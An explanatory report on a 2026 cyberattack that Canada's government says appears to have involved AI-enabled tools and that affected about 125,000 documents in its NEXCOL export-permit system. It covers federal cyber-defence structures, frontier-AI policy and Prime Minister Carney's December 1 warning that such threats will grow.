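# Mark Carney's warning about AI and national security after the 2026 cyberattack on the Canadian government

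## Canada's cyber defences and its AI security policy before the breach

On December 1, 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed that a cyberattack on federal government networks had compromised some data (Global News, *Carney says some Canadian data has been ‘compromised’ in AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Carney said that advances in artificial intelligence (AI) would make such threats grow, and Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand put the number of affected documents at about 125,000 (Associated Press, in SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack*, 2026). The government believes that the attackers used AI tools, and its own cyber agency had been warning Canadian organizations about AI-assisted attacks for months.

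### Who defends federal networks

In January, the Auditor General's office told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts (2026) that three central bodies share the task of defending the Canadian government's computers: the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) and Shared Services Canada. All three work with individual departments, which keep a good deal of authority over their own systems.

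The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees how the government runs itself. Its Secretariat writes the security policies that departments have to follow and houses the Chief Information Officer of the Government of Canada (the Government CIO). The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals-intelligence agency, gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications. It also defends government networks through its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), which advises companies and other organizations outside government as well. In a June statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) described itself as the government's "technical and operational authority for cyber security".

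Shared Services Canada supplies common computing services, including internet connections, to much of the government. In *2025–26 Supplementary Estimates (C)*, the agency said it blocks about 6.5 trillion cyber threats a year, or 18 billion a day. Numbers that large can only come from automated probing and automated filtering. They show how much routine probing the government faces, but give very little indication of how its defences would cope with a determined intruder. The agency was also planning a security information and event management system, software that collects records from many machines in one place so that analysts can spot an intrusion sooner.

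In *Shields Up! Perspectives on Cyber Security Best Practices in Canada*, Tea-Duncan (2026), the government's chief information security officer, described a horizontal framework of common policy laid over the "vertical" authorities that each department holds under the Financial Administration Act. Responsibility for information technology and its security is therefore shared. The two main policies cover different sets of organizations. The Policy on Service and Digital applies to 97, and the Policy on Government Security applies to 101. Each department's deputy head (the senior public servant in charge) is accountable for protecting its systems. Under the deputy head are a chief information officer, a chief security officer and a designated official for cyber security, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada centralizing cybersecurity efforts of federal IT departments*.

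The Auditor General examined how well these defences worked in a report tabled on October 21, 2025. Officials summarized its findings for members of Parliament in *Auditor General Report on the Cyber Security of Government Networks and Systems*. The auditors found that the government had tools to defend its networks and a "sound and comprehensive" cyber security plan, but that key projects were running late, including some meant to give the government a better view of cyber events and to coordinate its response. Treasury Board policies required only 85 of 204 federal organizations, about 42%, to use Shared Services Canada's internet service, and some small departments and agencies did not use its security services. The auditors told the public accounts committee about gaps in monitoring and in the response to attacks in progress. The audit came a year before the November 2026 intrusions and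 cannot explain them, but its findings point to weak coordination and coverage more than a lack of tools.

The Government of Canada Cyber Security Event Management Plan assigns roles to central bodies and departments for coordinating the response to an incident. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explained on November 30, in its *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), that the Government CIO represents the interests of the whole government when an event affects, or may affect, the delivery of programs and services. The CIO speaks about the overall response and about "enterprise-level" actions, those taken across all government systems at once.

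That same statement, in which the government first disclosed the intrusions, illustrates the division of labour. The CIO's office announced that the government might take some public web pages and services offline while staff applied security patches. It credited the Cyber Centre with the layered defences around the networks and left "the responsible department" to notify affected people and organizations.

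The plan and the policies around it have limited reach. The Government of Canada counts the plan among the tools of its Enterprise Cyber Security Strategy, which covers systems up to the Protected B level (sensitive but unclassified information whose release could cause serious injury), as well as Secret systems that support government operations. The strategy encourages federal bodies outside the Treasury Board's authority to adopt the Board's requirements as far as they can, but does not oblige them to.

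### What an AI-enabled attack is

An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which the attackers use AI tools for one or more stages. In an ordinary intrusion, the attackers search the internet for exposed systems and look for a way in, such as a weak password or a program with a known flaw. Once inside, they explore the network, seek wider access, and copy or damage what they find. People used to do much of this by hand, or with separate tools that each needed an operator. An agentic offensive framework is software that lets AI models carry out these linked stages with little human direction. The software uses the search results directly to attempt the break-in, and it can then repeat the whole sequence on the next target.

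The Cyber Centre explained what had changed in two publications in the autumn of 2026. The first, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), appeared on October 25, after Microsoft reported that a Chinese hacking group had used a framework called ARTEX against hundreds of organizations. ARTEX helped the group identify targets, test passwords and explore the systems it had entered. The Cyber Centre pointed out that these techniques already existed and that the new development was the ability to link, automate and repeat them across many targets. In some cases, the attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after selecting it.

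An attacker's speed matters because organizations take time to fix flaws in their software. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it issues an update called a patch, which every organization that uses the software must install on its own machines. Until then, anyone who knows about the flaw can exploit it. A slow attacker may arrive after the patch is installed, but one working through thousands of targets at once will find the organizations that have not yet installed it. The Treasury Board Secretariat made the same point in its November 30 statement, saying that attackers mostly rely on well-known techniques and vulnerabilities, but that AI helps them find and use those vulnerabilities more quickly, which leaves organizations less time to respond.

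According to the Cyber Centre, people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee these attacks, while machines do more and more of the work. The phrase "AI cyberattack" can wrongly suggest that an AI system is acting on its own.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's second publication, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), went online on the night of November 20, ten days before the government disclosed the intrusions into its networks. In it, the centre named three tools it was tracking and estimated their shares of the AI-enabled attack infrastructure its analysts had identified worldwide.

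| Tool | Share of observed infrastructure |
|---|---|
| ARTEX | about 46% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 28% |
| PentAGI | 14% |
| Several others | the remainder |

These shares describe infrastructure, so they do not show how many attacks each tool supported or how many succeeded. Some of the infrastructure may also be legitimate. Public reports described ARTEX as a framework for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weak points. Attackers can use the same software, and nobody can easily withdraw it. ARTEX's developer closed its source code on October 8, 2026, but by then others had copied the project more than 12,000 times. The Cyber Centre told organizations to expect such a tool to stay in circulation.

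The advisory also covered activity in Canada. The Cyber Centre knew of activity from servers running ARTEX that had been aimed at Canadian organizations in several sectors for months. It had not attributed this activity to anyone, and it cautioned that an organization could be targeted without becoming a victim. It also recalled two warnings from September. Early that month it had reported that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet, in a campaign that affected energy, water and food facilities among others. On September 29 it had issued a statement about suspicious activity, including suspected AI agents, aimed at publicly accessible websites, some of which belonged to the Government of Canada. So federal officials had reason to think of their own systems as targets at least a month before they detected the November intrusions.

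The Cyber Centre judged that AI was "almost certainly" lowering the barriers to entry, so that people with limited technical expertise could use public AI models maliciously. In October it wrote that much of this activity was still widespread and noisy enough for sophisticated defenders to detect, but that AI-enabled attacks would likely become more targeted and harder to detect as the technology improved.

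The Cyber Centre recommended long-established security practices: requiring strong multi-factor authentication, limiting each account's access, patching internet-facing systems promptly, keeping security logs and maintaining protected backups. It said AI makes these practices more important. It also advised organizations to decide in advance who has the authority to cut off an account, a network or a service, and to rehearse incidents that unfold within hours instead of days. It warned that decisions that once left time for discussion may soon have to be made within minutes.

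That advice is hard for a government structured like Canada's to follow. A company can give one person the authority to disconnect a system, but federal authority is spread across about a hundred organizations and three central bodies. The auditors had also found that the projects for coordinating a response were behind schedule. An attack that gains privileged access in three hours could be over before the right officials agree on what to shut down.

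### Warnings about frontier AI in the spring and summer

In the first half of 2026, Canadian agencies began to treat frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as a distinct security problem. In April the federal regulator of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), told the firms it supervises that such models sharply reduce the time they have to respond to risks. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that could find software flaws, chain them together and write the code to exploit them at machine speed. OSFI questioned whether the usual practices for patching and incident response, which firms may not have built for such a scale, would still work.

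In early June, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, confirmed that Canada had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving a small group of trusted organizations restricted access to Mythos. Tech Newsday's *Canada gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI through Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Canada would take part through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The program is meant to let defenders find their own vulnerabilities before comparable tools spread to attackers, though departments still have to fix the flaws that are found. This approach fits the advice in the Centre's *Frontier artificial intelligence*, which told organizations to treat frontier AI as both a risk that needs robust mitigation and a tool of defence.

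Later that month the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning to senior decision-makers. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." On June 24 the Cyber Centre followed with a statement urging organizations across Canada to act. The intrusions into federal networks came to light five months later.

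The government also released a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, with large sums for computing power, talent and Canadian companies. Eom (2026) argued in *AI for All, Security for Whom?* that the strategy uses the language of security but is structured as an industrial policy. This is a critic's reading, but it identifies a split that the national security strategy would repeat in October, when it treated AI as both a danger to withstand and an industry to build.

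### The Treasury Board's direction to departments

The Treasury Board Secretariat issues a Security Policy Implementation Notice when it wants departments to apply its standing policies to a particular problem. A typical one, which took effect in October 2025, is meant to move every federal system that uses cryptography to encryption that future quantum computers could not break (Government of Canada, 2025). It reinforces requirements that already exist under the Policy on Government Security and the Policy on Service and Digital.

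An earlier notice, the Government of Canada's *Improving GC Cyber Security Health* (2024), dealt more directly with the weaknesses that AI-enabled attackers exploit. It took effect on August 14, 2024. The Secretariat sought to shrink the government's "attack surface", the points at which an outsider can try to get in, as soon as possible. It wanted departments to aggressively address vulnerabilities that attackers were already known to exploit, and to make measurable progress in tracking their own equipment and its flaws. Two years before the breach, federal policy already called for the basic measures that the Cyber Centre would recommend against AI-enabled attacks.

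A newer notice, "Direction on Government of Canada Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Era", deals explicitly with AI. It was not on the official list, the Government of Canada's *Security Policy Implementation Notice* (2025), in mid-March 2026, when the list had five entries, the latest from October 2025. By November 30, the Secretariat was linking to the notice from the statement that disclosed the intrusions. The notice therefore probably dates from the months between, when the Cyber Centre and its partners were issuing their warnings.

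The November 30 statement gives the notice's title but not its requirements or deadlines, so it is limited evidence of preparation. The Secretariat had issued departments a formal direction addressing frontier AI no later than when it told the public about the intrusions. That does not establish that departments had acted on the direction before the attackers got in, and the auditors' findings of late projects and uneven coverage are a reason not to assume they had.

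### Bill C-8 and the operators of critical systems

Parliament's main cyber security measure of 2026, Bill C-8, concerns a different set of networks. The bill, titled the Act Respecting Cyber Security, received Royal Assent on June 15, 2026, and became chapter 9 of that year's statutes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act (Bill C-8)*. One of its two main parts amends the Telecommunications Act to make security an explicit objective of telecommunications policy and lets the government compel companies to act against threats to the telecommunications system. The other creates a new law, the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act.

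According to the Government of Canada (2026), the new law applies to "designated operators", which are organizations in finance, telecommunications, energy and transportation that run services or systems the country depends on. They will have to protect their cyber systems, report significant incidents and maintain accountability measures meant to keep essential services running during an attack.

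The telecommunications changes took effect on Royal Assent, as Canadian Government Executive's *Canada moves to strengthen cyber security and protect critical infrastructure* reported, while the critical-systems part was to take effect in phases. The Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet, sets the starting dates by order, according to the law firm BLG's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2025, updated after the bill passed). Enactment in June therefore did not immediately require banks or pipeline companies to report incidents under the new Act.

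Even if fully in force, the Act would not have covered the systems that the attackers entered in November, including a Global Affairs Canada system for export permits, because Treasury Board policy governs those. The Act still matters for the wider threat, since the Cyber Centre had warned in October that an attack on a cloud provider, a supplier or an identity system can spread well beyond the first victim. Until the Act's duties take effect, much of the federal government's work with private operators relies on advice and voluntary preparation.

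### Frontier AI in the national security strategy

Carney's government published *The Plan for a Stronger Canada*, the country's first national security strategy in 22 years, on October 29, 2026, about a month before it disclosed the intrusions. The previous strategy, Paul Martin's *Securing an Open Society* of 2004, responded to the security environment after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Canada's National Security Framework Will Live or Die*, da Mota (2026) judges that it largely failed once the government changed in 2006. Carney later said that the new strategy had identified the threat behind the breach.

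The Privy Council Office's *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026) mentions frontier AI in one sentence of its opening chapters, where the government lays out its aims. To withstand "great power rivalries, authoritarian aggression, frontier AI, climate change, and pandemics", it says, Canada needs "reliable intelligence, space-based communications, secure telecommunications, and data storage". Two of these needs, secure telecommunications and data storage, have some bearing on cyber defence.

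The sentence does not specify what frontier AI might do to Canada. It could refer to cyberattacks, disinformation, dependence on foreign technology companies or AI systems that escape human control. The opening chapters, from Carney's message to the start of the part on economic security, do not contain the word "cyber". They mention AI once more, in a footnote that includes "cloud and AI compute" among the emerging technologies that make up the first of eight "Strategic Capabilities" the government wants to build.

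Intelligence is more prominent in the strategy, as one of its five foundations along with economic security, foreign policy, defence and public safety. In his message, Carney promised that Canada would "collect actionable intelligence". The launch release included modernizing intelligence capabilities to anticipate and counter emerging threats, as summarized in Xinhua's *Canada unveils first national security strategy in over 20 years* (2026). That wording is broad enough to cover AI-enabled attacks but doesn't mention them. Under public safety, the same summary lists foreign interference, espionage, violent extremism and transnational organized crime. A foreign state's theft of government files would count as espionage, though the summary doesn't mention such theft explicitly.

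This vagueness is defensible. Lagassé (2026) writes in *Defence in the National Security Plan* that the government deliberately kept the document short because five more detailed policies are still to come, one for each foundation. Lagassé adds that the government left even the document's two central ideas, strategic autonomy and national resilience, undefined so that each policy can adapt them. Detail on AI and cyber threats would most naturally belong in the policies on intelligence and public safety. Canada also had a separate cyber strategy, Public Safety Canada's *Canada's National Cyber Security Strategy* (2025), which has a whole pillar on detecting and disrupting cyber threat actors.

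Da Mota called the plan a serious document but argued that Canada cannot be autonomous while it relies on digital systems it neither owns nor controls. Da Mota also said the plan's success would depend on whether the government was willing to define digital sovereignty forcefully. The same concern applies to cyber defence, since Canada got early access to a leading tool for finding flaws through an American company's program.

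Judging by the wording of those opening chapters, Carney's later claim is loosely true. His government had put frontier AI on a short list of national dangers before it told the public of any breach. But the chapters did not describe the particular danger of attackers using AI to break into government networks and take documents. An official who wanted to know how such attacks work, or wanted a practical list of what to do about them, would have needed the bulletin that the Cyber Centre had published four days earlier.

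## The export-permit breach, from discovery to the figures released by December 3

On November 25, 2026, Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, learned that someone had broken into New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), the web system it uses to license exports of weapons and other sensitive goods. As of December 3, NEXCOL was still the only federal system from which the government had confirmed a loss of data, although officials had been detecting intruders on federal networks for several weeks.

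### What exporters file in NEXCOL

Companies must apply for a permit before exporting military equipment and some other goods and technology with strategic uses from Canada. The goods include arms, ammunition, armoured vehicles and surveillance aircraft, and the applicants range from small start-ups to firms with thousands of employees and offices in several countries, according to Trinh (2026) in *Why some defence companies feel exposed after the AI Cyberattack on Canada*. NEXCOL handles these applications, along with permits to import arms and related certificates. It received 5,724 export permit applications in 2025, according to departmental figures cited in ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Got Into Canada’s Military Export Permit System* (2026).

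Officials cannot judge an application without knowing what the item is and who will end up with it. Al Vigier, chief executive of Caseway, an AI automation company with military contracts, told Trinh that a file therefore lists the product, the buyer, the destination and the end user (whoever will operate the equipment, who may not be the buyer). For a defence company, Vigier said, that amounts to the whole product line and customer list in one place. A competitor with such a file would know which customers to approach and what they already buy.

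The head of a robotics company, whom Trinh did not name, said that a sophisticated intelligence service could use the combined records to build a fairly detailed picture of Canada's emerging defence industry, including capabilities that companies have not made public. The executive added that more than half of Canada's defence exports go to the United States, so the attackers may also have obtained information about American clients. Ali Dehghantanha, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity at the University of Guelph, told CBC News that permit files can reveal who builds Canadian military technology and where it goes. "That's a map for spies," he said, as quoted in *Federal cyberattack disrupts military hiring, exposes export files* (Wilson, 2026).

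The records could also help attackers with further attacks through phishing, which means imitating a trusted sender to trick someone into opening a file or giving up a password. Most people have learned to distrust vague messages, but an exporter who gets an email with the correct application number, customer and product has good reason to believe it comes from the permit office. Vigier expected affected companies to receive such emails.

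These are all outsiders' judgments about what permit files usually contain. An unnamed source told CBC that the documents in this breach hold military and commercial information. The government released the number of documents but did not describe their contents, so it is unclear how many concern weapons and how many are routine paperwork.

### Discovery and restoration, November 25 to 28

Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand said in Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026) that the department found the breach after the government had detected unauthorized activity within its networks. NEXCOL went offline while staff added protective measures and tested the system, and the department restored all services on Saturday, November 28. It worked with the Cyber Centre and with privacy and security specialists.

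The Department of National Defence told CBC that it had noticed "suspicious activity" at the same time and had taken down one of its web pages as a precaution on November 25, Wilson reported. Neither department has said whether the two events were connected.

Some news reports misdate the breach. Xinhua's *Canada says 125,000 government files affected in cyber breach* (2026) and IANS's *Canada says 125,000 govt files affected in cyber breach* (2026) both date it to November 25, but Anand said the department "became aware" of it that day. The attackers may have entered hours or weeks earlier, and the government has published no date for the intrusion. A Canadian Press report, *‘We are not doomed’* (Karadeglija, 2026), places a December 2 conference "a day after" the apparent attack, but Anand released the figures on December 1, after the breach had been discovered.

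Exporters apparently went back to using NEXCOL before anyone told them about the breach. The system returned on a Saturday, and Anand said she instructed her officials to contact the affected users the following Monday, five days after the discovery. The department may have needed that time to work out whose files the attackers had reached. But during those five days, a company whose records the attackers had would have had no particular reason to suspect an email containing accurate details about its permit.

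### The two statements of November 30

The government went public with two statements on the evening of Monday, November 30. The office of the Government CIO issued the first. Anand issued the second shortly afterwards, according to *AI-assisted cyberattack appears to have breached Canada’s military export system, government says* (Riehl, 2026).

The CIO's office wrote that the unauthorized activity officials had been detecting on federal networks for several weeks "appears" to be the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools. The Canadian Press' *Federal government detects potential AI-powered cyberthreat* (2026) pointed out that the office did not name the affected systems or say whether the intruders had obtained any data. Anand then named one system, NEXCOL. She also did not say whether anyone had taken information from it, although her order to contact "impacted users" suggested that someone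 had.

Anand said that officials found the NEXCOL breach after they had detected the wider activity, and that the wider activity appeared to involve AI. She did not say that the same people were behind both or that the intruders in NEXCOL had used AI tools, though much of the coverage took the two statements as describing a single attack. A common source is plausible, since the breach surfaced during the same investigation. The Canadian Press' *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026) treats the breach as part of a broader pattern of intrusions. But the order in which officials discovered the breach and the wider activity is weak evidence of who was responsible.

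On the day of Canada's disclosure, Britain announced that AI tools had enabled an attack on its welfare and pensions department. The European Commission had reported an AI-assisted attack earlier in November. According to *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (Gillies, 2026), the Canadian government did not link its own intrusions to either attack and said only that organizations in Canada and around the world had detected similar incidents. Unrelated attackers using the same public tools would also produce similar incidents, so the remark does not imply a single campaign.

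### The scale of the breach

On the morning of December 1, Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed to reporters that there had been "some data compromise". Anand said later that day that the breach had affected about 4,600 people and organizations and about 125,000 documents, and the department had by then contacted all of those affected (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026, *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack*).

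The 125,000 documents amount to about 27 for each affected person or organization, and about 22 for every export application that NEXCOL received in 2025. Either each application carries many attachments or the attackers reached records from several years, and quite possibly both. The published figures do not show which. The number of years matters to exporters because one year of permits shows a company's current business, while several years would also show how its products and customers have changed.

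The department qualified its figures with the words "At this point" in the passage quoted by IANS, so the count could rise as the investigation continued. Vigier's company had not received a notice when he spoke to Trinh later in the week. That fits the department's claim to have contacted everyone affected, provided its list was complete.

Officials also described what had happened to the documents differently. Anand and her department said the breach had "affected" them, while the defence minister, David McGuinty, said data had been stolen, according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. "Affected" could mean that an unauthorized person was able to get at the documents, or that someone viewed, copied or altered them, whereas "stolen" means the attackers have copies. It is safer for exporters to assume theft, but the department's wording leaves unclear how many of the 125,000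 documents the attackers took.

### Services that went offline

Several federal services were unavailable during the same week. The CIO's office had warned of such precautionary shutdowns in its November 30 statement. A shutdown of this kind reflects officials' concern about a system and does not show that attackers had entered it.

My Service Canada Account was unavailable for four hours on the morning of December 1, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *Carney Warns AI Security Risk Will Grow After Canada Cyberattack* (2026). Residents use the site to look up their pensions and other government benefits, so a breach of the personal information it holds would be far more serious for the general public than the one at NEXCOL. The government reported no loss of data from the site. Brent Arnold, a privacy lawyer, warned CBC that attackers could obtain social insurance numbers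 and passport details from the tax agency or the immigration authorities in a future attack.

It was less clear at first what had happened to the Canadian Armed Forces recruitment portal. The portal went offline during a hiring drive, after years of military personnel shortages, and would-be recruits could not start their applications online. McGuinty confirmed that the attack had hit the recruitment website, and Wilson reported on December 2 that the breach had "also reached" the Department of National Defence. But the next day the Cyber Centre said that the portal had gone offline as a precaution because of suspicious online activity, and that no data had been lost, according to The Canadian Press.

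The two accounts can both be true, since attackers can probe or even disrupt a website without reaching the records behind it. The Cyber Centre's account is the better guide to whether recruits' information was exposed, because it is later, more specific, and comes from the agency that defends federal networks.

Riehl noted that the government had also taken some websites offline in October to patch two newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. Neither of the November 30 statements mentions those flaws, and nothing published by December 3 ties them to NEXCOL.

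### The Cyber Centre's finding of December 3

On Monday the government had described weeks of unauthorized activity across its networks without putting any limit on the damage. In its statement on Thursday, December 3, the Cyber Centre called the loss of export-control data a "serious breach" and said that no other incidents had compromised information, which limited the confirmed damage to one system in one department.

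The finding's reliability depends on how thoroughly investigators had searched, and there is no public account of that. To rule out a loss, they would have to examine activity records on many systems. The Auditor General's office had reported gaps in the monitoring of government networks a year earlier, and an intruder who copies files from a poorly monitored system may leave little trace. The investigation was also only weeks old. The finding is best read as what the Cyber Centre knew on that date, and there is no public evidence against it.

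### What remained unknown

The government had not attributed the breach to any person, group or state. On December 1 Anand told Bloomberg Television that it was not clear who was responsible and that her teams were working to find out. The next day McGuinty said that the attack was under control but that he had nothing new to report about who was behind it or the scale of the damage, according to Karadeglija. McGuinty told reporters that such attacks may come from criminals, states or independent hackers, and that motive is hard to establish.

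McGuinty also cautioned that the Communications Security Establishment might never be able to name the culprit publicly because of limits on what it can disclose. Carney went slightly further on December 3, saying it was possible to "narrow the field of state and non-state actors". The anonymous robotics executive who spoke to Trinh believed that Russia was responsible and that Canada's support for Ukraine might have been a reason, but officials had named no country.

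It was also unclear whether the attackers had been looking for export records at all. Trinh calls NEXCOL the primary target, and the value of its contents makes a spy agency an obvious suspect. But the Cyber Centre had been warning about tools that apply the same techniques to large numbers of systems. An attacker could have used one on many federal websites and got into NEXCOL because it had a weakness the others lacked. A criminal group that came across the files by chance could still sell them to a foreign state, so the damage might be much the same even though the motive would be quite different.

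The government did not explain how the attackers got in. Its references to patches suggest that it was worried about software flaws, but staff were patching systems across the government as a precaution, so the patches do not identify the weakness in NEXCOL. The attackers could also have used a stolen password. Officials did not say how long the intruders had access. The government detected activity on its networks in general over "several weeks", and the intruders could have been inside NEXCOL for all of that time or for only a few hours.

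As ThreatRoundup observed, the two November 30 statements also do not explain why officials believed the attackers had used AI-enabled tools. Neither statement names a tool. In the CIO's statement, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat referred readers to the Cyber Centre's November 20 advisory. That advisory, published five days before Global Affairs Canada learned of the breach, describes a worldwide trend and some activity aimed at Canadian organizations.

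Such evidence is hard to find because AI-enabled attackers mostly exploit the same known flaws as everyone else, so investigators could not tell from the flaw alone whether a person or a program had found it. They would need other signs, such as commands arriving faster than a person could type them, or connections from servers already known to run a framework like ARTEX. The government may well have had such evidence and withheld it to avoid helping the attackers. It still chose the word "appears", and Anand repeated it in her own statement. By the end of the week, headlines were calling the incident an "AI cyberattack" without that qualification.

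## What Carney said on December 1

Carney spoke to reporters as he arrived on Parliament Hill in Ottawa on the morning of Tuesday, December 1, about the intrusions his government had disclosed the evening before. When he spoke, the public knew that someone had broken into the export-permit system but not whether the intruders had obtained anything. *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* (2026), an Associated Press account of the exchange published by ABC News, was online by 10:39 a.m. Anand released the number of documents later that day.

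The exchange was short, and CTV News posted a video clip of part of it. News organizations transcribed Carney's words slightly differently. Some differences hardly matter, such as "There's some data compromised" in the Associated Press report and "There is some data compromise" in the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. But a difference in his best-known sentence, the one about AI, does matter. *Canada targeted in cyberattack, PM Carney says some data compromised* (Caruso-Moro, 2026) quotes him as opening it with "As a general point". The other two reports leave that phrase out.

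### The facts he confirmed

The main news was the "data compromise", which neither of Monday's statements had confirmed. The phrase does not confirm a theft, and "some" did not indicate the scale, which turned out to be about 125,000 documents.

Carney also explained why federal services were going offline. He said that vulnerabilities around the world required "a series of patches and fixes", and that installing them often led to "some denial of service or suspension of service". He attributed the interruptions to the need to act much faster than in the past. Carney was using "denial of service" to mean interruptions caused by the government's own repairs. Security specialists use the term for a kind of attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic until nobody else can reach it.

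In the same answer, he said Canada was "very much at the forefront" of the countries making these repairs. The published quotations include no evidence for this claim. It is hard to reconcile with the Auditor General's report from a year earlier, which found that key cyber security projects were running late, though a government can be slow with large projects and still install urgent patches quickly.

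His other factual claim was that Canada had identified the threat in its national security strategy, released about a month earlier. The Associated Press paraphrased this remark rather than quoting it, so his exact wording is uncertain. The strategy's opening chapters name frontier AI but not attacks on government networks. In his own message, which the Privy Council Office published with the strategy, Carney does not mention AI. He warns more generally that Canada's "deep integration with other countries" has become a vulnerability.

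The remark suggests that the breach did not surprise the government. However, Carney is not reported to have said that the government had prepared for the danger, which is harder than naming it in a strategy.

### The forecast about AI

Carney's prediction about AI and security made headlines abroad. In the Associated Press version, he said, "This type of a threat to our national security, to our security ..."

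The missing phrase, "As a general point", makes clear that Carney is talking about a class of threats and where they are heading. A reader who doesn't see it will probably take "this type of a threat" to mean the breach itself, and think he is saying that AI was behind it. Even in the fuller version, he treats the breach as an example of that kind of threat, so he clearly implied a connection. But he presented no finding about how the attackers got into the export-permit system or what tools they used. The government's public position on that was still what it had said on Monday evening, that the wider activity on its networks "appears" to involve AI-enabled tools.

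Some coverage implied that Carney had gone further. Europe 1's *Cyberattaque menée avec l'aide de l'IA au Canada* (2026), written with the news agency AFP, opens by reporting that he had announced a loss of data after a cyberattack carried out with the help of AI, but it quotes only his forecast. Caruso-Moro wrote more cautiously of "apparent AI activity".

The sentence claims that the threat will grow and that AI will be the cause, and these claims need different evidence. More attacks would support the first claim without establishing the second, since attacks could also increase because relations between states get worse or governments put more services online. The strategy that Carney cited names "great power rivalries" and "authoritarian aggression" alongside frontier AI, but on December 1 he mentioned only AI.

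He also gave no date or quantity, and "increase" could refer to the number of attacks, their speed or the damage they do. Europe 1's French version uses *s'intensifier*, "to intensify", which points more towards severity. It is also unclear what "type" of threat he meant. If he meant AI-enabled attacks, the prediction is fairly safe, because they will become more common as more attackers adopt the tools, even if the total number of attacks stays the same. If he meant cyberattacks on the government in general, he was predicting that the overall situation would get worse, which is a bigger claim because it depends on whether defenders, who also have AI tools, can keep up.

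Two of his ministers made similar predictions at about the same time. In her statement later on December 1, Anand said cyberattacks would "become more pervasive with new technologies and AI", as Caruso-Moro and Niari reported. Her forecast was close to Carney's, but she gave AI as only part of the cause. The energy minister, Tim Hodgson, had spoken to Bloomberg the previous Friday, two days after Global Affairs Canada discovered the breach and three days before the public heard of it. He said AI was making threats "more challenging and potentially more dangerous" and called the contest with attackers "an ongoing game of cat and mouse", according to Claims Journal. That comparison allows for the defenders winning some of the time. Carney's "only going to increase" was the firmest of the three predictions.

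### What he promised

Carney first promised that the government would contact "those entities that are affected". Anand had already announced on Monday that she had told her officials to contact affected users. The government kept this promise soonest. By the evening of December 1, according to Anand, her department had reached everyone affected.

He also said the government would "take additional steps in order to tighten the defenses". He did not say what the steps were, which systems they would cover or when they would be finished, so almost any later measure would fulfill this commitment. He said he would speak again later in the week about what agencies across the government were doing to address the risks, and he held a news conference on December 3.

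Carney also said Canada was working with international partners, and he welcomed Britain's plan to put AI safeguards high on the agenda when it leads the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had announced the plan on Monday while warning that the world was at a decisive turning point with AI. "This is something that Canada has been pushing," Carney said, adding that he looked forward to working with the British. The reports do not mention any Canadian proposal to accompany the British plan.

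### What he left out

The Associated Press noted that Carney did not say what information the intruders had reached or how many people and organizations were affected. Caruso-Moro added that Carney did not explain what he meant by "entities". In the published quotations, he does not name the export-permit system or mention exporters, although Anand had identified the system the night before. Anyone who heard only Carney could have wondered whether tax or health records were involved.

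In her interview with Bloomberg Television, Anand called the breach "very concerning" for suppliers applying for permits and for government systems "across the board".

Timing probably explains some of these gaps. The figures came out within hours, so officials may still have been checking them, or Carney may have wanted to leave them to the responsible minister. His silence about the attackers is easier to explain, because Anand said the same day that her teams did not yet know who they were.

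The reports also do not mention a new law, new spending or a new organization. That is unsurprising for a few answers given on the way into a building, but it limits how much the warning reveals about government policy. Carney described a threat to national security that was bound to grow, and the only response he described in any detail was the patching already under way.

### His earlier statements on AI and security

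Carney had talked about AI risks several times in the preceding months, mostly costs, dependence on foreign suppliers and the lack of international rules. He came closest to his December forecast on May 28, at the Economic Club of New York. Van Dusen (2026), in *Mark Carney’s Economic Diplomacy and the Battle for Canada*, described that appearance as a "stability balm", an effort to present Canada as a reliable partner in an unstable world. Carney made the remark while answering the moderator's question about whether the world was entering a period of higher inflation.

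In Rev's transcript, *Carney speaks in New York City*, Carney listed three lasting pressures on prices. The first two were the breakup of global trade and the enormous construction of power plants and data centres for AI. The third, which he said had not yet arrived but was close, was the cost of cyber protection "occasioned by Mythos", the Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws. He expected "a big operating spend" and concluded that "the marginal cost of software is no longer zero".

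The marginal cost of software, meaning the cost of supplying one more copy, has traditionally been close to zero. Carney's point was that if AI keeps finding new flaws, whoever runs the software has to keep paying to protect it. He expected this to last "for some time". Six months before the breach, he was already predicting that AI would make computer systems more expensive to defend, though he was speaking to financiers about their expenses and did not call it a threat to national security. The May remark is more useful than the December one in one respect, because it names a model and a mechanism.

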